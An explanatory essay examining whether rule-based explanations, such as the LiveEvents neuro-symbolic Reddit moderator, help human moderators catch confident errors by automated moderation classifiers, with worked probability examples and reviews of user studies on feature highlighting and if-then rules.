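# Whether rule-based explanations help people detect wrong automated moderation decisions

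## Confident errors in moderation and how their detection is measured

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on an online platform. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so software makes many of these decisions, some of them wrongly. A confident error is a wrong decision to which the system assigns a high probability of being right. One proposal for catching such errors is to show people the rules that led to the decision, as Roig Vilamala, Braines and colleagues (2023) do with their prototype moderator LiveEvents in *Visualizing Logic Explanations for Social Media Moderation*. Experiments with other kinds of explanation, such as highlighted words, have given some researchers reason to doubt that this works.

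### From score to action

In a typical automated moderator, a classifier, which is a model trained on examples, gives each post a score between 0 and 1 for a category such as hate speech. Other software compares that score with a threshold and acts on the result. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human reviewer. Singh's *How Meta decides when AI can remove posts* (August 2026) reports that Meta removes a post automatically when its systems are "near-certain" of a violation and queues less certain cases for human review.

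The confidence threshold for removing a post is a policy choice. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking content down (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Suppose a wrong removal carries a loss of C_fp, a missed violation carries a loss of C_fn, and the post breaks the rules with probability p. The expected loss is C_fp·(1 − p) from removing the post and C_fn·p from leaving it up, so removal has the smaller expected loss once p exceeds C_fp/(C_fp + C_fn). A platform that considers a wrong removal nine times as bad as a missed violation should therefore remove posts when p is at least 0.9.

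That only works if about nine in ten posts with a score of 0.9 really do break the rules. A classifier whose scores match outcomes in this way is calibrated, and many classifiers are not. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested an unnamed low-cost commercial model on 142,658 comments that human raters had already labelled. Where the model gave a 0.97 probability that a comment was toxic, only 49% of the raters, on average, had called it toxic. Yadav deliberately oversampled disputed comments, but this does not account for the mismatch, because the average gap between the model's probability and the raters' share was 0.25 over the whole set and 0.33 on ordinary traffic. Yadav also tested 14 newer and larger frontier models, on only 56 comments, and measured calibration errors from about 0.05 to 0.19.

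One comment in the set begins "According to you illogic, it's the 49 dead victims fault." The model gave it a 0.96 probability of being toxic, while 30% of raters considered it toxic. The comment reads as a sarcastic reply to someone who had blamed the dead, so its writer is attacking the callous claim it contains. The model also gave a 0.97 probability that the comment was sarcastic, but it answered the two questions in parallel, with nothing connecting them. By majority vote, the toxicity score is a confident error. The raters split almost evenly on many of Yadav's other examples, where it is much less clear that the model was wrong.

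The usual safeguard is to send uncertain cases to people. *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers* (2022) formalizes this as a rule that accepts the classifier's answer if its uncertainty is at or below a threshold and otherwise has a human decide. A confident error has low uncertainty by definition, so no human reviews it under this rule.

The number of errors that escape human review depends on how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured this on about 1,400 items from seven public safety benchmarks. It set aside for human review the half on which each model was least confident, then counted the errors in the other half. For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate fell from 13.6% overall to 4.4% in the confident half, and for Gemma-2-9B from 17.3% to 8.4%. For OLMo-2-7B, it fell only from about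 32% to 24.7%. I would not apply these percentages to a live platform, because these are fairly small open models, well behind the best of 2026, and about half of the test items were harmful.

Hu also recalibrated the models with a standard correction that rescales each model's confidence by a single fitted number. This cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but did not change how the items were ranked, so a reviewer with time for half the queue would still receive the same half.

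### Who could notice the mistake

Automated moderation can flag harmless content or miss harmful content. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B let through 54% of the harmful ones, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Who encounters an error depends on which kind it is.

Users who report posts can catch harmful material that the system left up, but not wrongful removals, because they never see the removed posts. They normally see only the post, not the system's decision or its grounds. Reports have mattered more at Meta since January 2025, when Zuckerberg said the company would wait for a report before acting on less severe violations. But Meta's technology handles some reports without a human reader, according to company guidance updated in November 2024.

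The author of a removed post is in nearly the opposite position. Authors know what they meant, and they have a motive to contest the removal whether or not it was correct. In April 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact described such a case in *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* TikTok's automated systems had flagged a video in which a fact-checker gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. The notice cited "violent and criminal behaviour" and quoted a general guideline. TikTok rejected the appeal, then reinstated the video after Full Fact published its account, and confirmed a moderation error. Full Fact needed no explanation to know that the decision was wrong. What it lacked was something specific to appeal against, such as the passage or the condition that had triggered the removal. (TikTok published no score,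 so whether this was a confident error in the strict sense is a guess.)

Professional moderators know the policy and can reverse a decision, but they see only what the platform sends them. Meta orders their queue by how severe the potential harm is, how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to violate policy. A post that spreads slowly and that the system removed with high confidence may reach a moderator only if its author appeals, and perhaps not even then. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, Meta says users can still appeal and promises that a human will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. It makes no such promise for individual posts.

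### One removal, explained in four ways

In an invented example, a user posts, "My uncle says migrants are vermin. He should be ashamed." An automated moderator gives the post a 0.94 probability of being hate speech and removes it. The platform's policy allows people to quote hateful remarks in order to condemn them, so the removal is wrong.

A rule-based explanation states which explicit conditions were met and how they combine into the decision. Here the rule might be: remove a post if it names a protected group, and compares that group to something less than human, and does not quote the comparison in order to condemn it. The explanation would then list the findings:

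- names a protected group: yes (0.99)
- makes a dehumanising comparison: yes (0.98)
- quotes the comparison to condemn it: no (0.97)

If the three judgements are independent, their product is the 0.94 that the system reported. This type of system is called neuro-symbolic because neural networks judge the content and explicit logical rules combine their judgements. Each line in the list is a leaf judgement, a single judgement by a neural network that the rules take as input. An explanation read off the rules that computed the decision is a rule trace. If a language model instead decided first and wrote a similar list afterwards, that list would still be a rule-based explanation, but not a rule trace.

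Feature highlighting marks the words that most influenced the classifier, in this case probably "migrants" and "vermin", but does not show how they led to the decision. A structured explanation tags words by their role in a policy rule, so "migrants" is labelled "target" and "are vermin" is labelled "dehumanising comparison". A free-text rationale, written by a person or a language model, gives the reason in ordinary sentences, such as "We removed this post because it likens migrants to vermin, which degrades a protected group."

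The mistake in this example is the third leaf judgement, and only the rule-based explanation puts it on a separate line where somebody could dispute it. The other three explanations point to things that are in the post but leave out the uncle. I chose the example to show this difference, though. If the platform's rule had contained no condition about quotation, the rule trace would have shown two correct leaf judgements and a wrong removal.

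### What counts as detecting an error

Overreliance means accepting a wrong decision from the system, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. An explanation helps people detect errors if it reduces overreliance without simply making them reject everything. Several common measures cannot show whether an explanation has done this.

Agreement is the share of the system's decisions that people accept. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates the limits of this measure with a hypothetical system that is right in 66.7% of cases and that people follow in 66.7% of cases. At that same agreement rate, the final decisions are all correct if people reject only wrong recommendations, but only 33.3% are correct if they reject only right ones.

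Trust ratings are a less direct measure of whether people detect errors. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) stress in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is an attitude towards a system, whereas reliance is what a person does with a particular recommendation. Someone may distrust a system and still accept its answer for lack of time.

A moderator's overall accuracy can rise even when their detection of wrong decisions gets worse. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, there are two possible answers, and a moderator accepts 70% of its decisions at random. The moderator is then right on 66% of posts (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). If a persuasive explanation raises acceptance to 90%, still at random, accuracy rises to 82%, but the share of wrong decisions that the moderator rejects falls from 30% to 10%. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help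 People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, picked comments on which their model was often wrong, so that persuasion alone could not produce such a gain.

The remedy is to report two numbers. Accuracy on AI-error cases, c, is how often the person's final answer is right when the system's answer is wrong. Accuracy on AI-correct cases, a, is how often the final answer is right when the system's answer is right. With e for the share of system decisions that are wrong,

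overall accuracy = e·c + (1 − e)·a.

Suppose e is 10%, and an explanation raises c from 40% to 60% but lowers a from 95% to 90%. The results for 1,000 posts are as follows.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers on the 100 AI-error cases | 40 | 60 |
| Correct final answers on the 900 AI-correct cases | 855 | 810 |
| Correct final answers in total | 895 | 870 |

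People correct 50% more errors, but overall accuracy still falls from 89.5% to 87% because they also overturn more correct decisions, which are nine times as common as errors.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on e. Write *gain* for the rise in c and *loss* for the fall in a. Overall accuracy changes by e·gain − (1 − e)·loss, which is zero when

e = loss/(gain + loss).

In the example, this break-even error rate is 5/(20 + 5), or 20%. The explanation raises overall accuracy when the error rate is above 20% and lowers it when the rate is below 20%.

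The relevant e is the error rate among the posts a person sees. Two of the models Hu tested have error rates on opposite sides of the break-even point. If people checked the confident half of Qwen2.5-32B's decisions, where 4.4% were wrong, this explanation would lower accuracy by 3.9 points. In OLMo-2-7B's confident half, where 24.7% were wrong, it would raise accuracy by 1.2 points. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a platform valued correcting one wrong decision as much as avoiding four wrong changes to correct decisions, it would break even at an error rate of 5/(4 × 20 + 5), or about 6%.

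Both calculations assume that c and a stay the same when e changes, which is doubtful. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that the many errors in their sample probably made participants more sceptical of the model. A value of c from an experiment with many errors may therefore be too optimistic for a queue in which errors are rare.

A low c can reflect mistakes people would have made on their own as well as mistakes caused by the system's advice. Some researchers ask for the person's own answer before revealing the system's. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks at cases where the two differ and counts overreliance when the person switches to a wrong recommendation. This isolates the effect of the advice, but it leaves out people who had already made the same mistake unaided, who also lower c. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study people who see the recommendation from the start, since many real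 decisions include no independent first judgement. That design needs a comparison group without the system's advice to separate errors caused by the advice from errors caused by the difficulty of the case.

When there are only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one is the same as finding the right one. Moderation often has more than two. A post may stay up, carry a warning, reach fewer people or come down, and it may come down under any of several policies. Suppose moderators reject 60 of 100 wrong decisions but choose the right alternative in only 30 of them. Overreliance is 40%, but c is 30%, not the 60% it would be with two possible answers. Carton and colleagues' participants also had to place each comment in one of four bands of toxicity, so someone who rightly rejected the model's band could still pick another wrong one.

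## The view that rules make errors visible

Roig Vilamala and colleagues assume that every automated moderator will make mistakes, and they designed the rule traces in LiveEvents to help people notice those mistakes. The system recommends whether Reddit should quarantine an entire subreddit (a user-run community) so that people no longer come across its content by accident.

Reddit could use such a tool. In *Are Proactive Interventions for Reddit Communities Feasible?*, Habib, Musa and colleagues (2021) attribute the site's trouble with hateful communities partly to having too few administrators to follow millions of posts and comments a day, and partly to fear of a backlash against bans and quarantines. A system that shows its reasons could help administrators find evidence faster and give them something to cite when a community objects.

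### From comments to a quarantine

LiveEvents has a neural layer and a logical layer. In the neural layer, a classifier estimates the probability that each comment contains hate speech. The demonstration uses BERT, a language model from 2018, trained for this task on ETHOS, a hate speech dataset. BERT is very old by the standards of 2026, but developers can replace it with any other pre-trained network, or several at once.

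The logical layer consists of rules in ProbLog, a language for logic programs with uncertain facts. A fact such as "comment 2 is hate speech" is either present or absent in an ordinary logic program, but in ProbLog it can carry a probability, which here comes from BERT. According to KU Leuven, the Belgian university that developed ProbLog, the software converts the program and the user's query into a weighted Boolean formula, which combines facts with AND, OR and NOT and gives each fact a weight. It then uses the formula to calculate how probable the queried statement is.

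People write the rules by hand. The method comes from ProbCEP, an earlier system built by members of the same group. ProbCEP does complex event processing, which means recognizing a large event from a pattern of small ones. *A Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Complex Event Processing* (2020) describes how the group first used it on CCTV footage. Pre-trained networks detected the small events in the video, and rules defined the large ones, such as a fight. In LiveEvents, the small events are hateful comments, and the large event is a subreddit's need for quarantine.

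That need can grow or fade as new comments arrive. *Combining Neural Networks with Symbolic Approaches to perform Complex Event Processing*, a thesis by Roig Vilamala (2022), describes ProbCEP in full. The program calculates an event's current probability from its probability one step earlier, the probability that something has just started it, and the probability that something has just ended it. It stores the last value because recalculating the whole history at every step would take too much time and memory. Some explanations in LiveEvents therefore cite only a run of hateful comments, while others also cite the system's previous confidence.

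### One decision, worked through

Roig Vilamala and colleagues print two explanations for quarantining a subreddit. In words, they are:

- comments 2 and 0 are hate speech
- comments 2 and 1 are hate speech, and comment 0 is not

LiveEvents obtains its explanations with a ProbLog method called k-best, which returns the k most probable explanations of a result, chosen so that no two can be true together. The second explanation means that comments 1 and 2 are enough for quarantine even if comment 0 is harmless, but it looks absurd because it seems to treat the harmless comment as a reason for quarantine. It includes the negated condition because, as Roig Vilamala's thesis explains, ProbLog can add the probabilities of two alternatives only if they exclude each other, so it attaches a NOT to one of them.

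Suppose BERT gives comments 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.97. (These figures are invented because the paper gives none for this case.) If the labels are independent, the explanations have the following probabilities.

| | With the negated condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Comments 2 and 0 | 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215 | 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215 |
| Comments 2 and 1 | 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.0437 | 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.8730 |
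| Sum | 0.965 | 1.79 |

The decision therefore has a probability of about 0.965, which is above the 90% that LiveEvents requires before anyone acts on a decision. Without the negated condition, the sum is no longer a probability, because it counts twice the cases in which all three comments are hateful.

Moderators do not need this bookkeeping, and it could mislead them. Someone who reads comment 0, finds it harmless and then sees "comment 0 is not hate speech" among the grounds for quarantine might think that the check had confirmed the decision. LiveEvents therefore simplifies the formula before displaying it. If comments 2 and 0 are both hateful, the first explanation already justifies the quarantine, so dropping the negated condition from the second does not change which cases lead to one. What remains is:

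2 and (0 or 1)

Unlike feature highlighting, this formula shows a moderator which checks matter. If comment 2 is harmless, there is little case left for quarantine. If comment 0 is harmless, the probability falls to 0.873, which is below the threshold. If comment 1 is harmless, it falls only to about 0.92, and the recommendation stands. On these figures, the decision is wrong 3.5% of the time, and comment 2 is harmless in 86% of those cases, so a moderator with time to read only one comment should read comment 2.

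LiveEvents colours each explanation by its likelihood, but Roig Vilamala and colleagues do not specify whether a simplified explanation's colour reflects its probability with or without the negated condition. For the second explanation, the probability is 0.04 with the condition and 0.87 without it. The difference matters because moderators may well skip an explanation whose colour marks it as unlikely.

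### The "gang" example

LiveEvents sends its decisions and explanations to Cogni-Sketch, a program in which people and software add to a shared diagram. Cogni-Sketch came out of DAIS, a research programme with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence. DAIS's page on the tool, *Cogni-sketch*, gives "rapid trust calibration" as one purpose of explanations, meaning that they should help people quickly work out how far to rely on an unfamiliar system.

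The diagram runs from left to right in order of time and has five layers of nodes. From bottom to top, they are:

1. the Reddit comments
2. BERT's prediction for each comment
3. the explanations
4. the decisions, with their confidence
5. graphs of how that confidence has changed, with a line at the 90% threshold

Colours show how likely each prediction, explanation and decision is. A moderator can trace a decision back through the explanation and the predictions to the comments.

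In the demonstration, LiveEvents wrongly decides to quarantine a subreddit. The moderator looks at the lower layers and finds innocuous comments that BERT has confidently labelled as hate speech. Many contain the word "gang", as in this invented example: "The whole gang is coming over for pizza on Friday." Roig Vilamala and colleagues consider the label somewhat understandable in certain contexts, but clearly wrong for these comments. They conclude that the diagram allows moderators "to easily identify that the system is wrong".

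The trace picks out the comments the decision is based on, which in a busy subreddit might be a few among thousands. The diagram then puts those comments side by side, so the repeated word is easy to notice. A moderator who saw the same comments hours apart, in between other cases, might correct every label without noticing the pattern.

The rules themselves contribute less to making the errors visible. The rule to quarantine a subreddit for repeated hate speech was reasonable, and the mistakes were all in the leaf judgements. A plain list of the comments with BERT's scores might have exposed the problem just as well, but the demonstration doesn't include that comparison. The diagram also has no node for the word "gang", so a person has to spot it.

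Once someone has spotted an error, they can correct it in the rules. Roig Vilamala and colleagues suggest requiring several language classifiers to agree before a comment counts as hateful, or adding a note for moderators to take particular care with comments containing "gang". Whether people find more errors when they can edit the rules themselves is a separate question, discussed later.

### When one word causes every error

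The "gang" example also points to a weakness in the confidence figure. Roig Vilamala and colleagues do not discuss this weakness, which is inferred here from the arithmetic, using the same invented probabilities.

If the three labels are independent, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.00015, or about once in 6,700 decisions. But if all three comments contain "gang" and BERT misreads the word, the labels will tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case, whenever BERT is wrong about comment 2, the one it labels most confidently, it is also wrong about the other two. All three labels are then wrong in 3% of cases, 200 times as often.

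The probability of the decision falls much less, from 0.965 to 0.95. If the labels fail independently, comment 1 serves as a backup for comment 0, and the chance that at least one of them is hateful is 0.995. That chance drops to 0.95 if the labels fail together, because comment 1 then adds nothing. Assuming independence can also lower confidence. For a rule that requires only comments 2 and 0 to be hateful, the probability is 0.92 under independence and 0.95 if the labels fail together.

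The overstatement can grow much larger when rules reuse earlier confidence. In a simplified version of such a rule, from Roig Vilamala's thesis, an event holds now if something has just started it, or if it held a step ago and nothing has ended it. Suppose each new batch of comments starts the event with a probability of 0.6 and nothing ends it. The confidence is 0.6 after one batch, 0.84 after two (1 − 0.4²) and 0.936 after three (1 − 0.4³), so the third batch takes it past the threshold. But if all three probabilities come from the same misreading of "gang", the second and third batches add no evidence, and the confidence should have stayed at 0.6.

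This may be the best argument for showing a trace. In the top layer of the diagram, the moderator would see a line rising steadily through 90%, which looks like mounting evidence whether it reflects three independent reasons or one mistake made three times. The bottom layer shows the repeated word, which reveals the mistake.

For the same reason, one of the proposed repairs, requiring several classifiers to agree, helps only if the classifiers make different mistakes. Classifiers trained on similar comments may all make the same mistake about "gang".

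### What the argument assumes

The inference from "the system shows its rules" to "people will notice its errors" has four premises:

- The trace is accurate.
- The error lies in a step that the trace shows.
- The person knows better than the system at that step.
- The person looks.

All four assumptions have to hold for the same error, so people can miss many errors even if each assumption is reasonable. To illustrate, if each held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones held, people would notice only 41% of errors (0.8⁴).

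LiveEvents does well on accuracy because its explanations are rule traces, not justifications written afterwards. A trace may still be incomplete, since k-best returns only the k most probable explanations. With k set to 1 in the worked example, the moderator would see comments 2 and 0 but not learn that comment 1 could replace comment 0. The trace also stops at the leaf judgements, so it records that BERT labelled a comment as hateful but not why. The same limit applies wherever neural networks supply the inputs to explicit rules, including in systems built on trees of legal conditions.

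The "gang" errors were easy to locate because each one was a wrong label next to the comment it described. ProbCEP's results on CCTV footage include a harder case. In one video, a white truck drives onto a pavement and hits a pedestrian. The system missed the accident, but it had raised a false alarm moments earlier, when a blue truck drove into view. A trace of that alarm would show that a network had detected activity, which explains very little. Roig Vilamala could only suggest that the dark blue truck stood out against its pale surroundings while the white one blended in. The rules required two detections of activity within 8 frames, and he found that a window of 16 frames would have caught the accident. But he already knew that an accident had happened, which a trace would not show.

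The case for human judgement is strong when people have context that the software lacks. *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams*, by Braines, Cerutti and colleagues, bases its whole approach on people observing a situation as it unfolds and passing on local knowledge that the software needs. *Human-Agent Knowledge Fusion*, a 2024 thesis by LiveEvents co-author Braines, also cites interviews with six intelligence analysts, from which Hepenstal and colleagues concluded that analysts cannot apply their expertise to a result given without the reasoning behind it. A moderator is in the same position if the system provides only "quarantine, 96%".

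The "gang" comments make this premise look safer than it is, because any fluent English speaker can tell that they are harmless. Moderators may not be able to judge unfamiliar slang or coded insults as easily. Yadav's raters split almost evenly on some comments, and it is unclear what knowing better would mean for comments like those.

Quarantine is a favourable setting for checking explanations because one decision affects a whole community and may justify several minutes of an administrator's time. Few platforms could spend that long on each removed post. Administrators are also likely to focus on the communities that LiveEvents recommends for quarantine. Roig Vilamala and colleagues mention both wrongly kept and wrongly removed content, but their example covers only a wrongful quarantine. An administrator has little reason to open the diagram for a hateful subreddit that the system has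 not flagged.

A clear display does not guarantee careful reading either. Braines quotes a warning by Kaur and colleagues that tools designed for effortless use can lead people to reason automatically and accept a system's output "without adequate deliberation". If they are right, a tidy diagram could discourage the scrutiny it is meant to support.

### No test with moderators

The LiveEvents paper is a three-page contribution to a conference's demonstration track. Its example uses synthetic comments, and its authors knew in advance that the decision was wrong. They report no user study, so "easily identify" is a claim about moderators that they did not test. The demonstration shows that a rule trace can expose a confident error, but not how often moderators would notice one or how many correct quarantines they would also overturn.

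No later test of LiveEvents with moderators appears to exist. The earlier evaluations in Roig Vilamala's thesis measured the software's performance. He tested whether ProbCEP detected violence and accidents in video, and he measured the speed of LiveEvents, which rose from 211 to 4,730 frames per second when the program reused its compiled rules instead of recompiling them at every step. Speed matters for live moderation, but it does not show whether people notice mistakes.

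In early 2022, Braines gave twelve people new to Cogni-Sketch two hours each to investigate a collection of tweets about face masks and record their findings in a diagram. All twelve managed it, and they gave the tool an average usability score of 72.1 out of 100, slightly above the usual average of 68. This is decent evidence that people can learn Cogni-Sketch quickly, but the participants were building their own diagrams and didn't have to decide whether a machine's conclusion was right.

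Braines came closer to the LiveEvents setting in a pilot in which several programs added detected events and explanations to a diagram of an unfolding crisis in a fictional city. The pilot used data prepared in advance and produced no quantitative results. The first attempt at automatic layout gave graphs that were either dense or scattered and hard to read, so Braines arranged the nodes by hand and had the programs reuse those positions. An active subreddit would add far more to the diagram than the pilot did, and a word repeated across comments might then be much harder to see.

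## The view that explanations persuade instead of warning

Roig Vilamala and colleagues expect moderators to use an explanation to check a decision. Sceptics think people are more likely to take it as a reason to agree. An explanation makes a decision look better founded, whether the decision is right or wrong. It also draws attention to what the system based its decision on, while the mistake may lie in something the system didn't take into account. In the example of the uncle who called migrants vermin, highlighting would probably leave "He should be ashamed" unmarked, even though that sentence makes the removal wrong.

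*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews the experiments behind this view. In some, simply showing an explanation increased trust in the system, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. In others, people who saw an explanation before forming their own opinion stayed close to the system's answer. Fok and Weld add that an explanation that fits people's intuitions can seem to confirm the answer, and that people may find it convenient to explain away one that doesn't. *Adjust for Trust* cites similar findings that readers tend to believe plausible-sounding free-text rationales without checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes using this effect by showing supporting explanations when a user's trust in the system is low.

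The sceptical view combines two claims, that explanations fail to alert people to errors and that they make people accept more errors. The first could be true without the second, so each needs separate evidence.

### Highlighted words in toxic comments

Carton and colleagues tested feature highlighting on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Participants predicted whether under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or over 75% of other people would call a comment toxic. To establish the right answers, the researchers first had 54 crowdworkers rate each of 96 comments. They recruited 480 more people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, divided them among six conditions and gave each person 48 comments. Participants earned $1.25 plus five cents for every correct prediction.

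The model consisted of two neural networks trained together. One selected words from the comment, and the other predicted toxicity from those words alone. Participants saw the selected words highlighted in red.

The model picked the right band for 86% of ordinary comments. The experiment used comments chosen to include many of the model's mistakes. By the new ratings, the model was right on 37.5% of these, and people working without help were right on 54.4%. Participants were warned in the instructions that the model was "not entirely reliable".

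| Condition | Accuracy | Agreement with model | False negatives | False positives | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction, no highlighting | 0.544 | 0.432 | 0.276 | 0.179 | 10.16 |
| Highlighting only | 0.514 | 0.436 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 9.75 |
| Prediction only | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.315 | 0.160 | 11.87 |
| Prediction and full highlighting | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 9.95 |
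| Prediction and only the most toxic passage | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.357 | 0.116 | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keywords | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.346 | 0.135 | 9.88 |

In every row, accuracy and the two error rates add up to about 1, so a false negative here is a comment that someone placed in too low a band, not necessarily one they considered harmless.

The prediction itself was persuasive, raising agreement from 0.432 to 0.535. Adding highlighting barely changed accuracy (from 0.525 to 0.524) or agreement (from 0.535 to 0.533).

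The table also allows a rough check of how participants did when the model was wrong. When the model is right, agreeing with it means being right, so any difference between accuracy and agreement must come from the 62.5% of comments on which it was wrong. Dividing that difference by 0.625 gives how much more often participants chose the correct band than the model's wrong one on those comments. Without a prediction, the margin was 18 percentage points. Showing the prediction eliminated this margin (−1.6 points), and adding highlighting did not restore it (−1.4 points).

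This is good evidence that highlighting failed to alert people to errors. The sample was large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so the experiment could have missed a smaller benefit, but accuracy was a tenth of a point lower with highlighting. The experiment does not support the claim that highlighting persuades people, since agreement did not rise.

Seeing a prediction had slowed people down, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion, but highlighting cut the average time from 11.87 to 9.95 seconds. Carton and colleagues consider the time saved a benefit, but they also suggest that a moderator with enough time might do better without an explanation, because they would have to think more to resolve a disagreement with the model.

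Other experiments with explanations have also had disappointing results. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions made with and without explanations, on either census data or data about criminal defendants. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people given feature-based explanations were less accurate on cases the AI got wrong than people working without AI. The wrong advice may account for some of that loss, but people who saw the advice with examples of similar cases kept their accuracy, so the kind of explanation seems to have mattered.

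### What the highlighting left blank

Highlighting did change which mistakes people made. When people saw no prediction, highlighting raised false negatives from 0.276 to 0.353 and lowered false positives from 0.179 to 0.133. When they also saw the prediction, highlighting made them less likely to agree with a prediction that a comment was toxic and more likely to agree with a prediction that it was not.

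This asymmetry probably arose because the model had learned to highlight little or nothing in comments it classified as non-toxic. Participants could question a "toxic" prediction by looking at the highlighted words and deciding that they were not so bad, but to question a "non-toxic" prediction they had to search the whole comment for something the model had missed. Carton and colleagues conclude that people were fairly willing to criticise evidence but less willing to question its absence.

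For a platform, this means highlighting could help moderators notice wrongful removals but make them worse at noticing harmful posts that the system left up. An average over both kinds of error would hide the difference. However, when the prediction was shown, the changes in the two error rates were not statistically significant.

The keyword condition is the closest this experiment came to a rule. Carton and colleagues trained a second, much simpler classifier that gave each word a fixed weight regardless of context, and they highlighted the words with the most toxic weights, such as "morons". A moderator might infer the rule "a comment is toxic if it contains a word from the list", but the display did not include that rule, and the model had not used the list to make its prediction. People's accuracy was 0.518, not significantly different from the 0.524 with full highlighting, which showed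 the words the model had used. This suggests that people were not using the highlights to examine the model's reasoning.

Carton and colleagues suggest, in explaining their result, that the offensive words were easy to spot but it was hard to judge how other people would take them. Highlighting the words did little to connect them to the rating. A rule states that connection, which gives defenders of rules some encouragement, but this experiment leaves open whether rules would do better. Tests of structured explanations come closer to answering that question.

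The setting was also very different from professional moderation. The participants were untrained crowdworkers who saw each comment outside its conversation and predicted a popular verdict instead of applying a policy. The experiment took place in August 2018, and its recurrent neural networks are several generations behind current language models. A newer model would make fewer mistakes on these comments, but the remaining mistakes might be harder for people to notice.

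### If-then rules for insulin doses

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested rules more directly, in a medical setting. In *Evaluating XAI*, they asked healthy people to imagine having type 1 diabetes and to decide whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. Each situation listed three factors, such as the temperature, planned exercise or hours of sleep, and a fictitious system recommended a higher or lower dose.

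One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a rule that named the deciding factor and the threshold at which the advice would have changed. For example, the system might advise a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 °C, when it would have advised a normal dose above 30 °C. A third group saw the advice with two similar past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had. The researchers wrote the explanations, but the system followed thresholds of this kind, so the rules were close to rule traces.

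Van der Waa and colleagues expected the examples to be persuasive. They thought the rules, being dry and factual, would be much less persuasive and that people would instead learn from them when to distrust the system.

Their first experiment, with 45 people, measured understanding. After 18 practice cases, participants had to predict the system's advice in 30 new situations and name the factor behind it. People who had seen rules were better at naming the factor but not significantly better at predicting the advice. They also felt they understood the system better than people without explanations did. Across all participants, how well people felt they understood the system had practically no correlation with how well they predicted its advice (r = −0.007).

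The second experiment, with 45 different people, gave the system some wrong thresholds. For example, the correct dose was higher above 26 °C, but the system raised it only above 31 °C. Participants worked through 18 practice cases with feedback, then decided 30 more without it. The system's advice was wrong in a third of the cases in each set.

Both rules (p = 0.049) and examples (p < 0.001) made people follow the advice more often than no explanation did, but neither significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.192 across the three groups). The result for rules is fragile because each group had only about 15 people and the analysis excluded one member of the rules group who had followed the advice in just a third of cases. Excluding that person affected the outcome.

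Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations led people to follow advice "even when incorrect", but their measure of persuasion pools correct and incorrect advice. Something can still be inferred about the incorrect advice, because there were only two possible doses. When the advice is right, following it always makes the decision correct, and when it is wrong, following it always makes the decision incorrect. With a third of the advice wrong, the change in overreliance is therefore

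1.5 × (rise in following − rise in accuracy).

If people followed the advice 10 percentage points more often and their accuracy rose by 4 points, for instance, they accepted wrong advice 9 points more often. In the experiment, people followed the advice significantly more often, but their accuracy improved only slightly, and not significantly. This suggests more overreliance, though a separate result for wrong advice would have been stronger evidence.

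A moderator is better placed than these participants to spot the system's mistakes. An explanation that cited the 31 °C limit showed the mistake, but someone without diabetes could recognise it only by remembering the feedback from the practice cases. The experiment therefore tested rules on people who mostly knew no better than the system. A moderator who reads "quotes the comparison to condemn it: no" can look at the post and see that the line is wrong.

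The length of a rule may also matter. Van der Waa and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation in which explanations with too many rule factors encouraged people to rely too much on the system, while those with too few led them to rely too much on themselves. A moderation policy with several conditions and exceptions could easily have too many factors.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also compared examples with highlighted features. Explanations that included examples made people more willing to replace their own wrong answer with the system's correct one. There was also weak evidence that more able participants became less willing to keep their own correct answer when the system was wrong. This fits the insulin study, where examples were persuasive, but not the 2023 result, where they did no harm.

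### When an answer is cheap to check

Fok and Weld accept that most explanations fail, but do not think this is inevitable. They argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. Whether it accurately describes the system's reasoning matters much less, at least for a single decision.

Their main illustration is a maze that a system claims has a way through. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws its route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Many mathematical problems are also slow to solve but quick to check. The check can confirm the system's claim but not refute it, because a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.

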